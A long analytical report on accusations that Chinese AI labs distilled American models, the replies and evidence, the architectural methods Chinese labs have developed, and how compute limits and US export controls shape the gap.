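### Where permission comes in

Labs routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, the American labs' industry body, distinguishes authorised from adversarial distillation. Anthropic calls distillation illicit when a company does it covertly, on an industrial scale and without permission, and says that fraud usually makes it possible. Kratsios made a similar distinction in July, writing that legitimate distillation "plays a vital role" in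 open AI development, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

The line between acceptable and improper learning from American models depends mostly on contracts. OpenAI restricts the use of its models' answers to build competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic forbids it without permission. Toner (2026), a policy researcher, told the US Senate that the American companies considered the Chinese labs' conduct a breach of their terms of service. Such a breach is a lesser offence than theft, though American officials have warned that some cases could amount to theft of intellectual property. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* notes that the American labs also face lawsuits from artists, authors and media companies who say the labs illegally trained on copyrighted work.

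### What the accusers allege

OpenAI raised the issue first. After DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI said it was reviewing evidence that DeepSeek "may have improperly distilled" its models. *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* (Liu, 2026) reports that in February 2026 OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American work. The same month, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude through more than 16 million exchanges. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, Anthropic attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax and said that MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release.

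By September, Anthropic was describing activity more than ten times as large. It named seven Chinese companies and gave exchange counts for five, totaling about 190 million. The daily averages in the table assume that the counts for Alibaba and Moonshot cover all 92 days from May to July.

| Company | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
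| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

Alibaba leads on either measure. Anthropic says Alibaba collected the reasoning of two Claude Opus models to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. DeepSeek's traffic was heavier than Moonshot's while Anthropic was counting it. Anthropic gave no counts for the other two companies, SenseTime and MiniMax, but says SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude.

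These counts measure traffic, which is a poor guide to how much a lab's model learned. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and showed the customers its replies. Moonshot allegedly did this with almost 300,000 requests in ten days and kept at least some of the replies for training. Over ten days in June, most of Zhipu's exchanges were used to clean up text it had already collected. Zhipu also had Claude grade its models' answers, and Alibaba used it to help build software for developing models. Using an American model to grade answers or write software differs from copying its answers, and can produce a better model than copying would.

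On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, made a broader accusation, naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu. They wrote that distillation was "the core—not merely a supplement" of Chinese companies' strategy. According to Gizmodo's *U.S. Agencies Issue Stern Rebuke of China-Based AI Companies Over Alleged Distillation*, they thought the distillation took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the agencies inferred this awareness and presented no direct evidence that the state directed the work.

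Release dates make the agencies' claims about particular models easier to check. They say that DeepSeek's campaign contributed to the training of V3 and R1, and list Claude 3.7, GPT-5 and Grok 4 among the models it targeted. But V3 and R1 were both out by January 2025, seven months before GPT-5. The original versions could have drawn only on older models, such as the versions of GPT-4 also on the list, and GPT-5's answers can only have gone into later versions.

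The agencies also called DeepSeek's widely quoted $5.6 million training cost for V3 misleading because it left out the true cost of distilled data. The omission, whatever its size, supports the followers' own argument that a company saves a great deal when someone else has paid for the research.

The agencies' claim that Moonshot used data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3 has a similar difficulty. Because of the American restrictions in June, Anthropic had offered Fable 5 for only about 19 days when Moonshot released K3. That is long enough to collect examples for the last stage of post-training, and MiniMax's quick change of target suggests that a prepared lab could do it, but it is far too short to account for a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. The only attempt to collect data from Fable that Anthropic described in September was Zhipu's, and Anthropic says that Zhipu gave up. The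 agencies may have other evidence, but little besides the government's own statement publicly supports the most specific claim about K3.

In July OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called Moonshot's Kimi K3 "pretty good" and said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had trained on OpenAI's outputs (The Next Web, *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*). On 30 September OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). VOA described a narrower finding, that OpenAI had linked part of an effort to extract its models' hidden reasoning to people associated with Moonshot.

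OpenAI and Anthropic compete for customers with the companies they accuse. Anthropic has also long supported export controls, and it argued in February that its findings justified them because distilling on such a scale takes advanced chips. The agencies work for a government that wants to keep its lead, and Gizmodo linked the timing of their advisory to upcoming talks between the two countries on AI security. These interests do not make the counts wrong. Anthropic can see the traffic on its service, and it says it traced the campaigns to particular labs with high confidence. But the traffic does not show how good Qwen or Kimi would have been without distillation.

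### The replies

Moonshot denied the accusation over K3. It told China's National Business Daily in July that the gains came from original changes to the model's architecture, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. That may well be true, but Moonshot could also have used distillation, because architecture is the model's design and distilled answers are data used to train it, usually late in the process.

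Beijing defends distillation itself. It accused Washington of pursuing a "monopoly of the AI industry", according to The Korea Times, and has said that American companies do similar things. After Anthropic accused Alibaba of distillation in June, Tian Feng, a former dean of SenseTime's research institute, called the charge an attempt to "kick away the ladder", according to *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026).

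The American agencies accept that distillation is common. They mainly object to its scale and the lack of permission, so a general defence of distillation doesn't answer them. Chinese officials addressed this objection more directly in private talks in Chengdu in July. They told the US Commerce Department that they were open to acting where distillation amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitments, according to a Reuters report that NDTV carried in November 2026. Reuters also reported that Chinese developers have since asked their industry regulator where ordinary use of a foreign model ends and organised collection begins, which suggests that some of them think the American complaint could have consequences at home.

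### What Chinese documents show

For that report, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. This evidence is better than the accusations in one respect, because Chinese researchers wrote it themselves and had no reason to exaggerate how much they had learned from American models.

Reuters concluded that distillation had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. In an April 2025 paper, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. They refined and scored the material, then trained smaller Qwen models on it. In February 2026, researchers from Meituan and Shanghai Jiao Tong University described having GPT-4o write plans for groups of AI agents working on programming problems. A smaller model then learned from the plans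 how to organise such work. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation was attractive because one expensive question could be used repeatedly.

Beijing encourages distillation, though Reuters found no government document telling companies to distil American models. In January eight agencies published a policy package on AI in manufacturing, with guidance that supports distillation for industrial uses. The aim is to get small, cheap models into factories, which a company can do by distilling a Chinese model.

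The study that Reuters described most fully came from Shanghai Jiao Tong University two months before R1. In *O1 Replication Journey*, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2024) tested how far a team could get by simply training on answers from OpenAI's first reasoning models, the o1 series. They started with mathematics, having o1 write long solutions to olympiad-level problems and training one of Alibaba's Qwen models on tens of thousands of these solutions. The trained model solved 13 of 30 problems from an American mathematics competition, while o1-preview solved 12.

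The Chinese model's one-problem lead over o1-preview on 30 problems means little. Another paper, *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024), points out that the model was distilled from o1-mini, not o1-preview. o1-mini solved 21 problems, so the distilled model was still well short of the one it learned from.

For their second experiment, Huang and colleagues selected about 5,000 of the answers that showed reflection or self-correction and had GPT-4o mini translate them into Chinese. This gave them 10,750 training examples in two languages, all about mathematics. They trained a general Qwen model with 72 billion parameters on these examples, then tested it on other subjects.

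| What the test measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| General quality, first test | 81.6 | 88.0 |
| General quality, second test | 77.2 | 87.2 |
| Resisting pressure to agree with the user | 89.7 | 92.7 |
| Short factual questions in English | 10.6 | 10.4 |
| Short factual questions in Chinese | 47.1 | 45.8 |
| General facts about China | 69.1 | 62.7 |
| Safety, average of three tests | 94.3 | 93.0 |

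The model picked up o1's tendency to reason at length and check its work, which also helped on questions unrelated to mathematics. It learned no new facts, and its factual scores fell slightly on two tests and clearly on a third. Safety also fell slightly, which the researchers attributed to the lack of safety examples in the training data.

Huang and colleagues in Shanghai published the result partly as a warning, because they thought many teams were using this shortcut without admitting it. They argued that a model trained this way is limited by its teacher. They worried less about scores than about researchers, who they said stop developing new techniques and never learn to solve problems from first principles if they rely on the shortcut. Liang made a similar argument about copying, saying that the know-how stays with the people who found the method. The limit set by the teacher is less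 strict for a company with several teachers and its own reinforcement learning. According to CyberScoop, the agencies say Moonshot used 18 American models. But a company can hardly expect to lead this way.

How much distillation contributed to the flagship models is disputed. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The documents support the second view slightly better, since most of the cases Reuters describes concern smaller or specialised models. Settling the dispute would require training the same flagship model with and without American models' answers, which only the labs could do.

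### What happens when the answers stop

American labs got better at blocking distillation in 2026, which began a rough substitute for that experiment. Anthropic strengthened its detection when it launched Fable 5 in June and added further protections later in the year. If Chinese labs depended heavily on answers from American models, their progress should slow.

Zhipu had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November but missed the date. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that safeguards against distillation were part of the reason. Another person said the safeguards had also slowed Moonshot. On 23 November Zhipu instead released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. GLM-5.5 is about four times that size.

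Zhipu says that a new design lets GLM-5.4 perform like a model with two to three trillion parameters. But according to Xataka's *China se hizo un hueco regalando sus modelos de IA*, the company published no benchmark results at launch and admitted that the model tends to get stuck in overlong reasoning. In one early independent test, GLM-5.4 took 431 minutes, against 109 for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, and used about 15 times as many tokens. The overlong reasoning could come from a lack of good examples of concise reasoning or from an untried design.

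The delay is hard to attribute to blocked distillation alone because Washington tightened its chip rules in the same weeks. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told VOA that blocked distillation hurts post-training, so it should first delay the smaller updates between major releases, while a compute shortage hurts the large pretraining runs that flagships need. By that reasoning, a compute shortage looks like the likelier cause, since Zhipu released its update in November but not its flagship. The new chip rule probably did not cause the missed date, because it took effect only on 19 November and gave existing operators until February to obtain permission. Zhipu was already short of chips, though, and its flagship will also need post-training, which blocked distillation could slow.

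The blocking is also incomplete. As answers from Anthropic's and OpenAI's models became harder to get, Moonshot began distilling models from Google and Meta, according to one of Reuters' sources. If that continues, Chinese labs may slow only a little even if they depend heavily on American models, so their continued progress would not show that they can do without those models.

ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly barred its researchers from distilling rivals' models in 2023 and accepted slower progress as a result (Stan 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*). Neither Anthropic nor the American agencies named ByteDance in September. If the ban held, safeguards against distillation should hardly affect the company, though the chip rules still could. The comparison with Zhipu and Moonshot is only partial, because ByteDance has far more money and could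 pull ahead of them in 2027 for that reason alone.

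## What Chinese labs have invented

Distillation gives a model examples to learn from, but a lab also needs a model design and a training procedure. The public record is better on these methods than on distillation. DeepSeek and Moonshot publish technical reports that cite the earlier research behind each part of their models, so readers can check how much of the work was new.

### Degrees of originality

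People who argue about whether Chinese labs copy or invent often mix up several kinds of work. The table sorts that work by what a lab knows when it starts.

| Kind of work | What the lab knows at the start | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | The method and the result | Building a model on the published design of Meta's Llama |
| Reproducing a known result | That somebody has done it, but not exactly how | Matching a closed model such as OpenAI's o1 |
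| Improving a known method | A method that works, within limits | Making a training method stable for a much larger model |
| Inventing a method | A goal worth reaching, but no good way to reach it | Finding a new way to store what a model has read |
| Opening a new research direction | Neither the method nor whether the goal is reachable | Teaching models to reason by reinforcement learning |

A new direction also requires other labs to follow it, so nobody can identify one until those labs have changed how they build or train models. The table runs from the least original work to the most original, but more original work is not always harder. Reproducing a closed model can take more effort than improving a published method, and the lab may have to invent something to do it.

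### Multi-head latent attention

DeepSeek-V2 introduced multi-head latent attention, a clearly new method that reduces how much a model has to store about the text it has already read.

Each layer of a language model computes a query, a key and a value for every token, all of them lists of numbers. The query represents what to look for in the earlier text, the key is a label that later queries can match, and the value holds the information that a match passes on. To process a new token, the layer compares the token's query with the keys of all earlier tokens and averages their values, giving more weight to closer matches. The layer does this in many parallel units called heads, each with its own keys and values.

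The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change, so the model stores them in a *key-value cache* instead of recomputing them at every step. The cache grows with every token. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025) explain in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* that chips can calculate much faster than they fetch these numbers from memory, so the cache soon limits how fast the model can generate text.

DeepSeek's design stores a compressed version of each token's keys and values. Each layer takes the list of numbers that represents a token, h, and multiplies it by a matrix, a grid of trained parameters. This gives a much shorter list, c = W₁h, which the model stores instead of the full keys and values. When later tokens need the keys and values, two more matrices rebuild them for all the heads at once, as k = W₂c and v = W₃c. Training adjusts all three matrices along with the rest of the model, so c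 comes to hold what later tokens tend to need. The usual way of marking word order does not combine well with this compression, so the model also stores one short key for position, which all the heads share.

*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the settings for V2's successor, which kept the same attention design. V3 has 61 layers with 128 heads each, and every key and value has 128 numbers. Without compression, each layer would store 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers per token. With compression, it stores 576, of which 512 are for the short list and 64 are for position. At two bytes per number, the whole model stores about 70 kilobytes per token instead of 4 megabytes. Zhao and colleagues also give 70 kilobytes for V3.

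In 2019, Noam Shazeer of Google proposed a simpler way to save memory, multi-query attention, in which all heads share one key and one value. Grouped-query attention, also from Google, is a compromise in which each group of heads shares a pair. The table applies each design to a model with V3's layers and heads, using the common choice of eight groups for grouped-query attention.

| Design | Numbers stored per token in each layer | Memory per token | Memory for a 100,000-token document |
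|---|---|---|---|
| Standard attention | 32,768 | 4 MB | 400 GB |
| Grouped-query attention | 2,048 | 250 KB | 25 GB |
| Multi-head latent attention | 576 | 70 KB | 7 GB |
| Multi-query attention | 256 | 31 KB | 3 GB |

Multi-query attention stores less than DeepSeek's design, but *Towards Economical Inference* (2025) and *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) both note that sharing keys and values makes a model worse. DeepSeek's achievement was to match the quality of standard attention while using far less memory. Its design needs 98 percent less than standard attention and 72 percent less than grouped-query attention, which Llama already used. Waves put V2's memory use at 5 to 13 percent of the usual amount, a saving between those two figures.

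An AI researcher told Waves in 2024 that hardly anyone had successfully changed the attention mechanism since its invention, let alone proved a change at large scale. That claim overlooks grouped-query attention. Liang Wenfeng was more modest about V2. In ChinaTalk's translation, he called it quite ordinary among the many innovations in the United States every day, and said it surprised people there because a Chinese company had made it.

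Other developers have since adopted the method. The French company Mistral used it in Mistral Large 3, released in December 2025. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a 688-billion-parameter Korean model, built for a government programme, that also uses it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the full designs of their leading models, so outsiders cannot tell whether they use it.

### R1 and the recipe for reasoning

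DeepSeek introduced a reinforcement learning method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) in early 2024. It improves on proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which OpenAI published in 2017. Both methods reward a model for answers that turn out better than expected, so they need an estimate of the expected result. With PPO, developers train a second model, often as large as the first, to make this estimate. GRPO needs no second model because it has the first attempt the same problem several times and compares each attempt's score with the group's average.

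Suppose a model tries a problem eight times and solves it twice. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. GRPO subtracts the average from each score and divides by the standard deviation, which gives each right answer 1.73 and each wrong answer −0.58. Training then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every adjusted score is zero, so the model learns only from problems it sometimes solves.

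DeepSeek used GRPO to train R1 and released the model under a licence that lets anyone reproduce and reuse it, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). DeepSeek also published its training method, whereas OpenAI had kept secret how it trained the earlier o1. DeepSeek gave a base model problems whose answers a computer program can check, such as mathematics and code, and rewarded correct answers. An experimental version, R1-Zero, was trained without human examples of step-by-step reasoning but learned to write longer solutions and check its own work.

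R1 therefore reproduced a known result, and OpenAI deserves credit for pioneering the approach. But DeepSeek had to work out much of the method itself, and researchers without access to OpenAI's work learned it from DeepSeek. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) cites both R1 and o1 as the models that established this way of improving AI. The American agencies say that distilled data also contributed to R1. If so, some of its training was closer to copying, although another model's answers would not have given DeepSeek the reinforcement learning method.

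Western developers quickly adopted DeepSeek's training recipe. Hugging Face added GRPO to its training library within weeks and started a project called Open R1 to reproduce R1 from DeepSeek's description.

### Muon at a trillion parameters

An optimiser is the rule for changing a model's parameters after each batch of text. Most labs, including DeepSeek for V3, used AdamW, which sets the size of the change separately for each parameter. In 2024 Keller Jordan and colleagues, working outside the Chinese labs, published an alternative called Muon, which treats each matrix of parameters as a whole. A proposed change to a matrix combines many independent directions, a few of which are usually much stronger than the rest. If three directions have strengths of 10, 1 and 0.1, the weakest hardly affects the model. Muon brings all three close to 1, so the model also learns from the weak ones.

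Yang Zhilin said in January 2026 that Muon had doubled what Moonshot's models learned from each token, according to ChinaTalk. By that estimate, Kimi K2 learned about as much from its 15.5 trillion training tokens as it would otherwise have learned from 31 trillion. But Muon also made large training runs unstable, because the scores from comparing queries with keys could grow too large. Moonshot added a technique called QK-Clip, which shrinks the matrices that produce the queries and keys when this happens.

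According to *Kimi K2* (2025), the trillion-parameter model completed pretraining without a loss spike, a sudden rise in error that can force a lab to restart from an earlier copy. Moonshot had improved a known optimiser and took a considerable risk in using it, because a failure halfway through such a run can waste months of compute.

DeepSeek then used Muon for most of V4. It did not need QK-Clip, because V4's attention design already limits the scores. DeepSeek also changed the calculation that evens out the strengths. Eight fast steps now bring the strengths close to 1, and two slower steps settle them there.

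### Kimi Linear

Moonshot's Kimi Linear, a 48-billion-parameter model from 2025, replaces the growing cache in most of its layers with a memory that stays the same size however long the text becomes. For each new token, the layer looks up what the memory already holds under that token's key, compares it with the new value and writes in only the difference. Older information gradually fades. Moonshot calls this method Kimi Delta Attention.

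Researchers at MIT and Nvidia had developed an earlier version of Moonshot's method, Gated DeltaNet, which Alibaba used in its Qwen3-Next model. Gated DeltaNet fades everything in a head's memory at the same rate, whereas Moonshot gave each part of the memory its own rate. If a memory keeps 90 percent of everything at each step, only 12 percent is left after 20 tokens. With separate rates, it could keep 99 percent of one part, such as the subject of a discussion, at each step and still have 82 percent of it after 20 tokens, while losing half of another part at every step. Moonshot's method is a useful improvement on a known one. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) points out that it is the same as Gated DeltaNet if all the rates are equal.

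Yang said that Kimi Linear outperformed full attention on long tasks and ran six to ten times as fast. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) provides better evidence of the improvement, from another developer that replaced Gated DeltaNet with Moonshot's method in models of 5 to 15 billion parameters. Scores rose by about two to six percentage points in mathematics and five on a general knowledge test, so the developer adopted the method. The gains might be different in a model as large as Kimi K3. *Complex KDA* (2026), a European academic study with German, Swiss and EU support, extends the method to represent more complicated patterns.

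### DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3

Multi-head latent attention shrinks the entry that a model stores in its cache for each token. DeepSeek V4 also reduces the number of entries. In some layers it merges every few tokens into one entry, and each query attends to only the most relevant entries. In others it merges many more tokens into each entry, and each query attends to all the entries. The most recent tokens stay uncompressed because they usually matter most. With a million tokens of text, V4-Pro needs 27 percent of the computation per token and 10 percent of the cache that DeepSeek's V3.2 needed, even though it has more active parameters.

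DeepSeek went further in September. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the model's main cache takes up 890 bytes per token, 437 times less than in DeepSeek's first model. A 100,000-token document would need about 89 megabytes, plus a fixed amount for the most recent tokens, compared with 7 gigabytes in V3. DeepSeek based part of this on YOCO, an earlier design in which the upper half of a model's layers reuses the cache from the lower half.

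Moonshot built Kimi K3 around its own attention method and used several other new parts. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* describes K3 as essentially a scaled-up version of Kimi Linear. The table lists the main parts of V4 and K3 and where each came from.

| Part | Model | Earlier work | What the Chinese lab changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many small experts | V4 | Google's GShard | DeepSeek divided the experts more finely and added shared ones that every token uses |
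| Predicting several tokens at once | V4 | Researchers at Meta | DeepSeek adapted it for V3 and kept it in V4 |
| Compressed attention | V4 | DeepSeek's own sparse attention | DeepSeek merged tokens before selecting among them |
| Constrained hyper-connections | V4 | ByteDance's hyper-connections | DeepSeek limited how the streams mix, to keep training stable |
| Muon | V4 and K3 | Jordan and colleagues | DeepSeek changed the calculation, and Moonshot now optimises each attention head separately |
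| Kimi Delta Attention | K3 | Gated DeltaNet, from MIT and Nvidia | Moonshot gave each part of the memory its own fading rate |
| Attention Residuals | K3 | Residual connections, from Microsoft's Beijing laboratory | Moonshot let layers weight earlier layers differently |
| Latent mixture of experts | K3 | Nvidia | Moonshot found a new way to spread work across 896 experts |

ByteDance and DeepSeek both changed the *residual connections* that link a model's layers. Normally, each layer adds its output to a running total that the next layer receives. ByteDance's hyper-connections keep several totals in parallel and mix them between layers, but DeepSeek found that this often made training unstable. If mixing made a signal 10 percent stronger at every layer, the signal would be about 300 times as strong after 60 layers. DeepSeek required the mixing matrix to have no negative numbers and every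 row and column to add up to 1, so mixing cannot amplify the signal.

Moonshot's Attention Residuals let each layer draw more on some earlier layers than on others, as *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* explains. Raschka reports that they improve results slightly but consistently, and add about 4 percent to training costs and 2 percent to the cost of running the model.

Moonshot AI says K3 converts compute into ability about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2 did. This figure combines the effects of the new design with those of better data and training methods, so it does not show how much the inventions alone contributed.

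K3 also borrowed from an American company, Nvidia, which published *LatentMoE* (2026) in January, six months before K3 came out. Raschka considers K3's version essentially the same as the one in Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. He compares the idea to DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention, because both compress data to make large layers more efficient. DeepSeek's work may have influenced Nvidia's, though the resemblance alone does not prove it.

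Chinese labs adopt one another's methods just as readily, and in this field they follow each other at least as closely as they follow American labs. Moonshot released the weights of K3.1 Pro in November, having replaced the latent attention in 24 of the model's 93 layers with sparse attention, another DeepSeek method. In those layers, each token attends to at most 2,048 earlier positions, about 0.2 percent of a million-token text. Zhipu's GLM-5.3-Flash combines Moonshot's attention method with DeepSeek's sparse attention and constrained hyper-connections.

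### Yao's argument about risk

At the January 2026 summit, Yao Shunyu of Tencent praised how quickly Chinese labs reproduce discoveries but criticized their reluctance to explore new directions. He said Chinese teams were confident they could work out pretraining within months, despite its difficulty, because they knew it was possible. He said few people wanted to explore long-term memory or continual learning, because they did not know how to do it or whether it could be done. He attributed this to the economy, the business environment and culture, and thought the main problem China had left to solve might be whether it could lead a new research direction.

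Lin Junyang of Alibaba made a similar point about money. He said rich Americans kept investing in early electric cars despite leaking roofs and fatal accidents, but he believed rich people in China would prefer something safe. However, he thought younger Chinese researchers were becoming more willing to take risks.

The inventions at DeepSeek and Moonshot show that Chinese labs do more than repeat what others have proved. Such work is risky, because a team may spend months on a new form of attention and end up with nothing. Still, most of these projects had a goal that others had already shown to be worthwhile and a quick way to measure progress. For example, Google's researchers had shown years earlier that a model could work with a smaller cache, and DeepSeek could check each attempt by comparing memory use and test scores.

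Long-term memory has no such test. Yao asked what a model would have to do to convince people that it could teach itself, and suggested making money as a trader or solving scientific problems that people had failed to solve. Lin said his team's attempts at memory had often been disappointing. He said a model could recall what a user had done, but using someone's name every time did not make it seem clever.

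The closest thing to a counterexample in 2026 is Engram, a memory module that DeepSeek built into V4.1-Flash. It adds 196 billion parameters to the model's 552 billion, and the model looks up only a few of them for each token. This gives the model more room for knowledge. But the added parameters stay fixed after training, so the model cannot use them to remember last week's conversation. In its V4 report, DeepSeek calls the ability to handle very long texts a foundation for exploring "future paradigms like online learning", in which a model would keep learning from experience.

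Zhipu's Tang Jie was more hopeful than Yao in January. He was confident that someone would open a new direction that year, perhaps in memory or continual learning, and hoped it would be Zhipu. One reason for his confidence was that universities had begun to catch up with companies in computing power. He said companies once had ten thousand chips for every one at a university and now had perhaps ten, and he thought academics were well placed to try new ideas. Another reason was that making models larger had become so expensive that efficiency mattered more.

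DeepSeek's own account of V4.1-Flash supports Yao better. It describes several new architectural features but says the post-training involved "no algorithmic innovation" and that all the important changes were in the data. This was one model, and DeepSeek had invented GRPO two years earlier, but it suggests that in 2026 even China's most research-minded lab invented more in architecture than in how models learn.

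Yao said research culture might differ more among American labs than between the United States and China. According to Liang, nobody had solved continual learning by May 2026, so it was not yet a difference between the two countries. Counting papers or citations would not settle the comparison, because it would favour DeepSeek and Moonshot, which publish their methods, over OpenAI and Anthropic, which keep much of what they invent secret.

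The origins of the parts in V4 and K3 are a better guide, though they cover only two models. Five of the eight parts began outside China, and the Chinese labs adapted or improved all five. Cache compression comes closest to a new direction of the labs' own, since developers in Korea and France now use DeepSeek's method, but it makes existing models cheaper to run rather than giving them a new way to learn.

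Residual connections are the exception among the eight. Four Chinese researchers at Microsoft's Beijing lab introduced them in 2015, and nearly every deep neural network has used them since. Researchers in China had already changed the field once while working for an American company, which fits Yao's view that the obstacle is the business environment and culture rather than a shortage of talent.

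## Whether computing power explains the gap

Liang Wenfeng explains the gap more simply than Yao does. He told DeepSeek's investors in May 2026 that "all the differences we see in talent, model capabilities, and applications" were ultimately due to computing power, according to the minutes that Zhang saw. If he is right, how many chips a lab can get matters more than whether it chooses to follow or invent.

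### Liang's figures

Liang said DeepSeek had computing power equivalent to about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips, most of it received in the previous two months. The series includes the H100, which began shipping in 2022. He said the world's largest models had roughly 800 billion active parameters and the most advanced Chinese models had tens of billions, about a tenfold gap. The gap would be sixteenfold for DeepSeek's own V4-Pro, which has 49 billion.

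Outsiders can check little of this because American labs do not publish the size of their leading models and DeepSeek has not confirmed the minutes. The chip analyst Dylan Patel had earlier guessed that DeepSeek had more than 50,000 chips of the H generation. Both figures could be right if many of those chips were weaker than the H100, but Liang was also asking for money to buy more.

His best-known figure, that DeepSeek had matched American results with about a twentieth of the computing power, resembles an estimate that Lin Junyang of Alibaba's Qwen team made in January. In ChinaTalk's translation, Lin said American compute might be 10 to 100 times China's.

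### From four times to a twentieth

In 2024 Liang had estimated that the best Chinese labs needed four times the compute of the best foreign ones because they trained models and used data less efficiently. Taken literally, the two estimates mean that DeepSeek went from needing four times as much compute as American labs to needing a twentieth as much, an 80-fold change in two years.

The 2024 and 2026 figures measure different things. The 2024 estimate compared labs that each used their own methods to reach the same result. In 2026 DeepSeek was reaching results that others had already reached, and according to the minutes it was 12 to 18 months behind. If a follower needs about a tenth of the leader's compute, as participants at the January 2025 meeting on DeepSeek thought, following accounts for a factor of ten and DeepSeek's own efficiency for a factor of two. Even a factor of two would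 be a large improvement on 2024, though distilled answers may account for some of it.

Liang first blamed weak methods for Chinese labs' need for extra compute, and later blamed scarce compute for their weaker models. Both can be true, because a lab with little compute runs fewer experiments, finds fewer ways to save compute, and so needs more of it. DeepSeek, which Liang founded, seems to have partly escaped this cycle with few chips, which counts against his claim that compute explains the whole gap.

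### What is left for research

A lab can do research only with the compute left over after serving customers. Lin complained that customers took most of Qwen's compute but gave no percentages, so the table uses invented shares to illustrate the arithmetic. In the table, the Chinese lab has a twentieth of the American lab's compute, and a proper test of one new idea is assumed to take five units.

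| | American lab | Chinese lab |
|---|---|---|
| Total compute | 1,000 | 50 |
| Serving customers | 500 (50%) | 40 (80%) |
| Left for research | 500 | 10 |
| New ideas it can test | 100 | 2 |

The American lab has 20 times as much compute in total but 50 times as much for research. If one new idea in ten works, the American lab can expect ten successes, while the Chinese lab has a 19 percent chance of finding even one. The Chinese lab could instead use its ten units to reproduce two methods that the American lab has already shown to work. Reproducing proven methods is the safer use of scarce chips, even for a lab whose researchers are equally good and equally willing to take risks.

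Growing use of a lab's models makes the problem worse by leaving less compute for research. If use of both labs' models grows by 10% and neither gets more chips, the American lab's research compute falls from 500 units to 450 and the Chinese lab's from 10 to 6. A lab that releases its weights can leave some of the work of running its models for users to other hosts.

Scarce computing power also limits the size of a lab's models. Liang said DeepSeek chose a size by working out what it had the resources to train, and that it would move on to 150 billion or more active parameters only after getting models with tens of billions right. He thought it might be able to do a much larger training run, but without the research that should come first.

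### The export controls

In October 2023, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its export licence requirement to advanced chips sent to other countries for companies headquartered in China. The rule did not specify whether this included foreign data centres that only rented computing time to such companies. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon ranked among the top importers of advanced chips, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), and data centres there sold computing time to Chinese customers.

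In January 2026 Washington relaxed its controls on direct sales to China of chips such as Nvidia's H200. It now reviews export applications case by case instead of presuming refusal, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Exports must still meet strict conditions, including a check of every shipment by an independent laboratory before it leaves the United States.

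The rule of 19 November covers rented chips. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that it requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere, that gives Chinese-headquartered companies more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of computing speed. That is about 750 H100s, less than 4 percent of what Liang said DeepSeek had. Data centres that share a workload count together, so a lab cannot avoid the limit by splitting a training run among small sites. A data centre that already has the chips must also get permission if it starts serving Chinese companies above the limit.

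Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that the rule covers anyone who trains models through remote access and then supplies them to Chinese companies. Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) describes a narrow exception for commercial recommender systems that do not generate content. The exception could help a company like ByteDance choose which videos to show its users, but not train a language model.

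BIS has not banned the rentals outright. In guidance published on 1 December, it told some operators already serving Chinese companies that they needed permission by 17 February 2027 to continue, and said it would review requests case by case, according to VOA. The amount of overseas compute Chinese labs lose depends on decisions BIS had not yet made.

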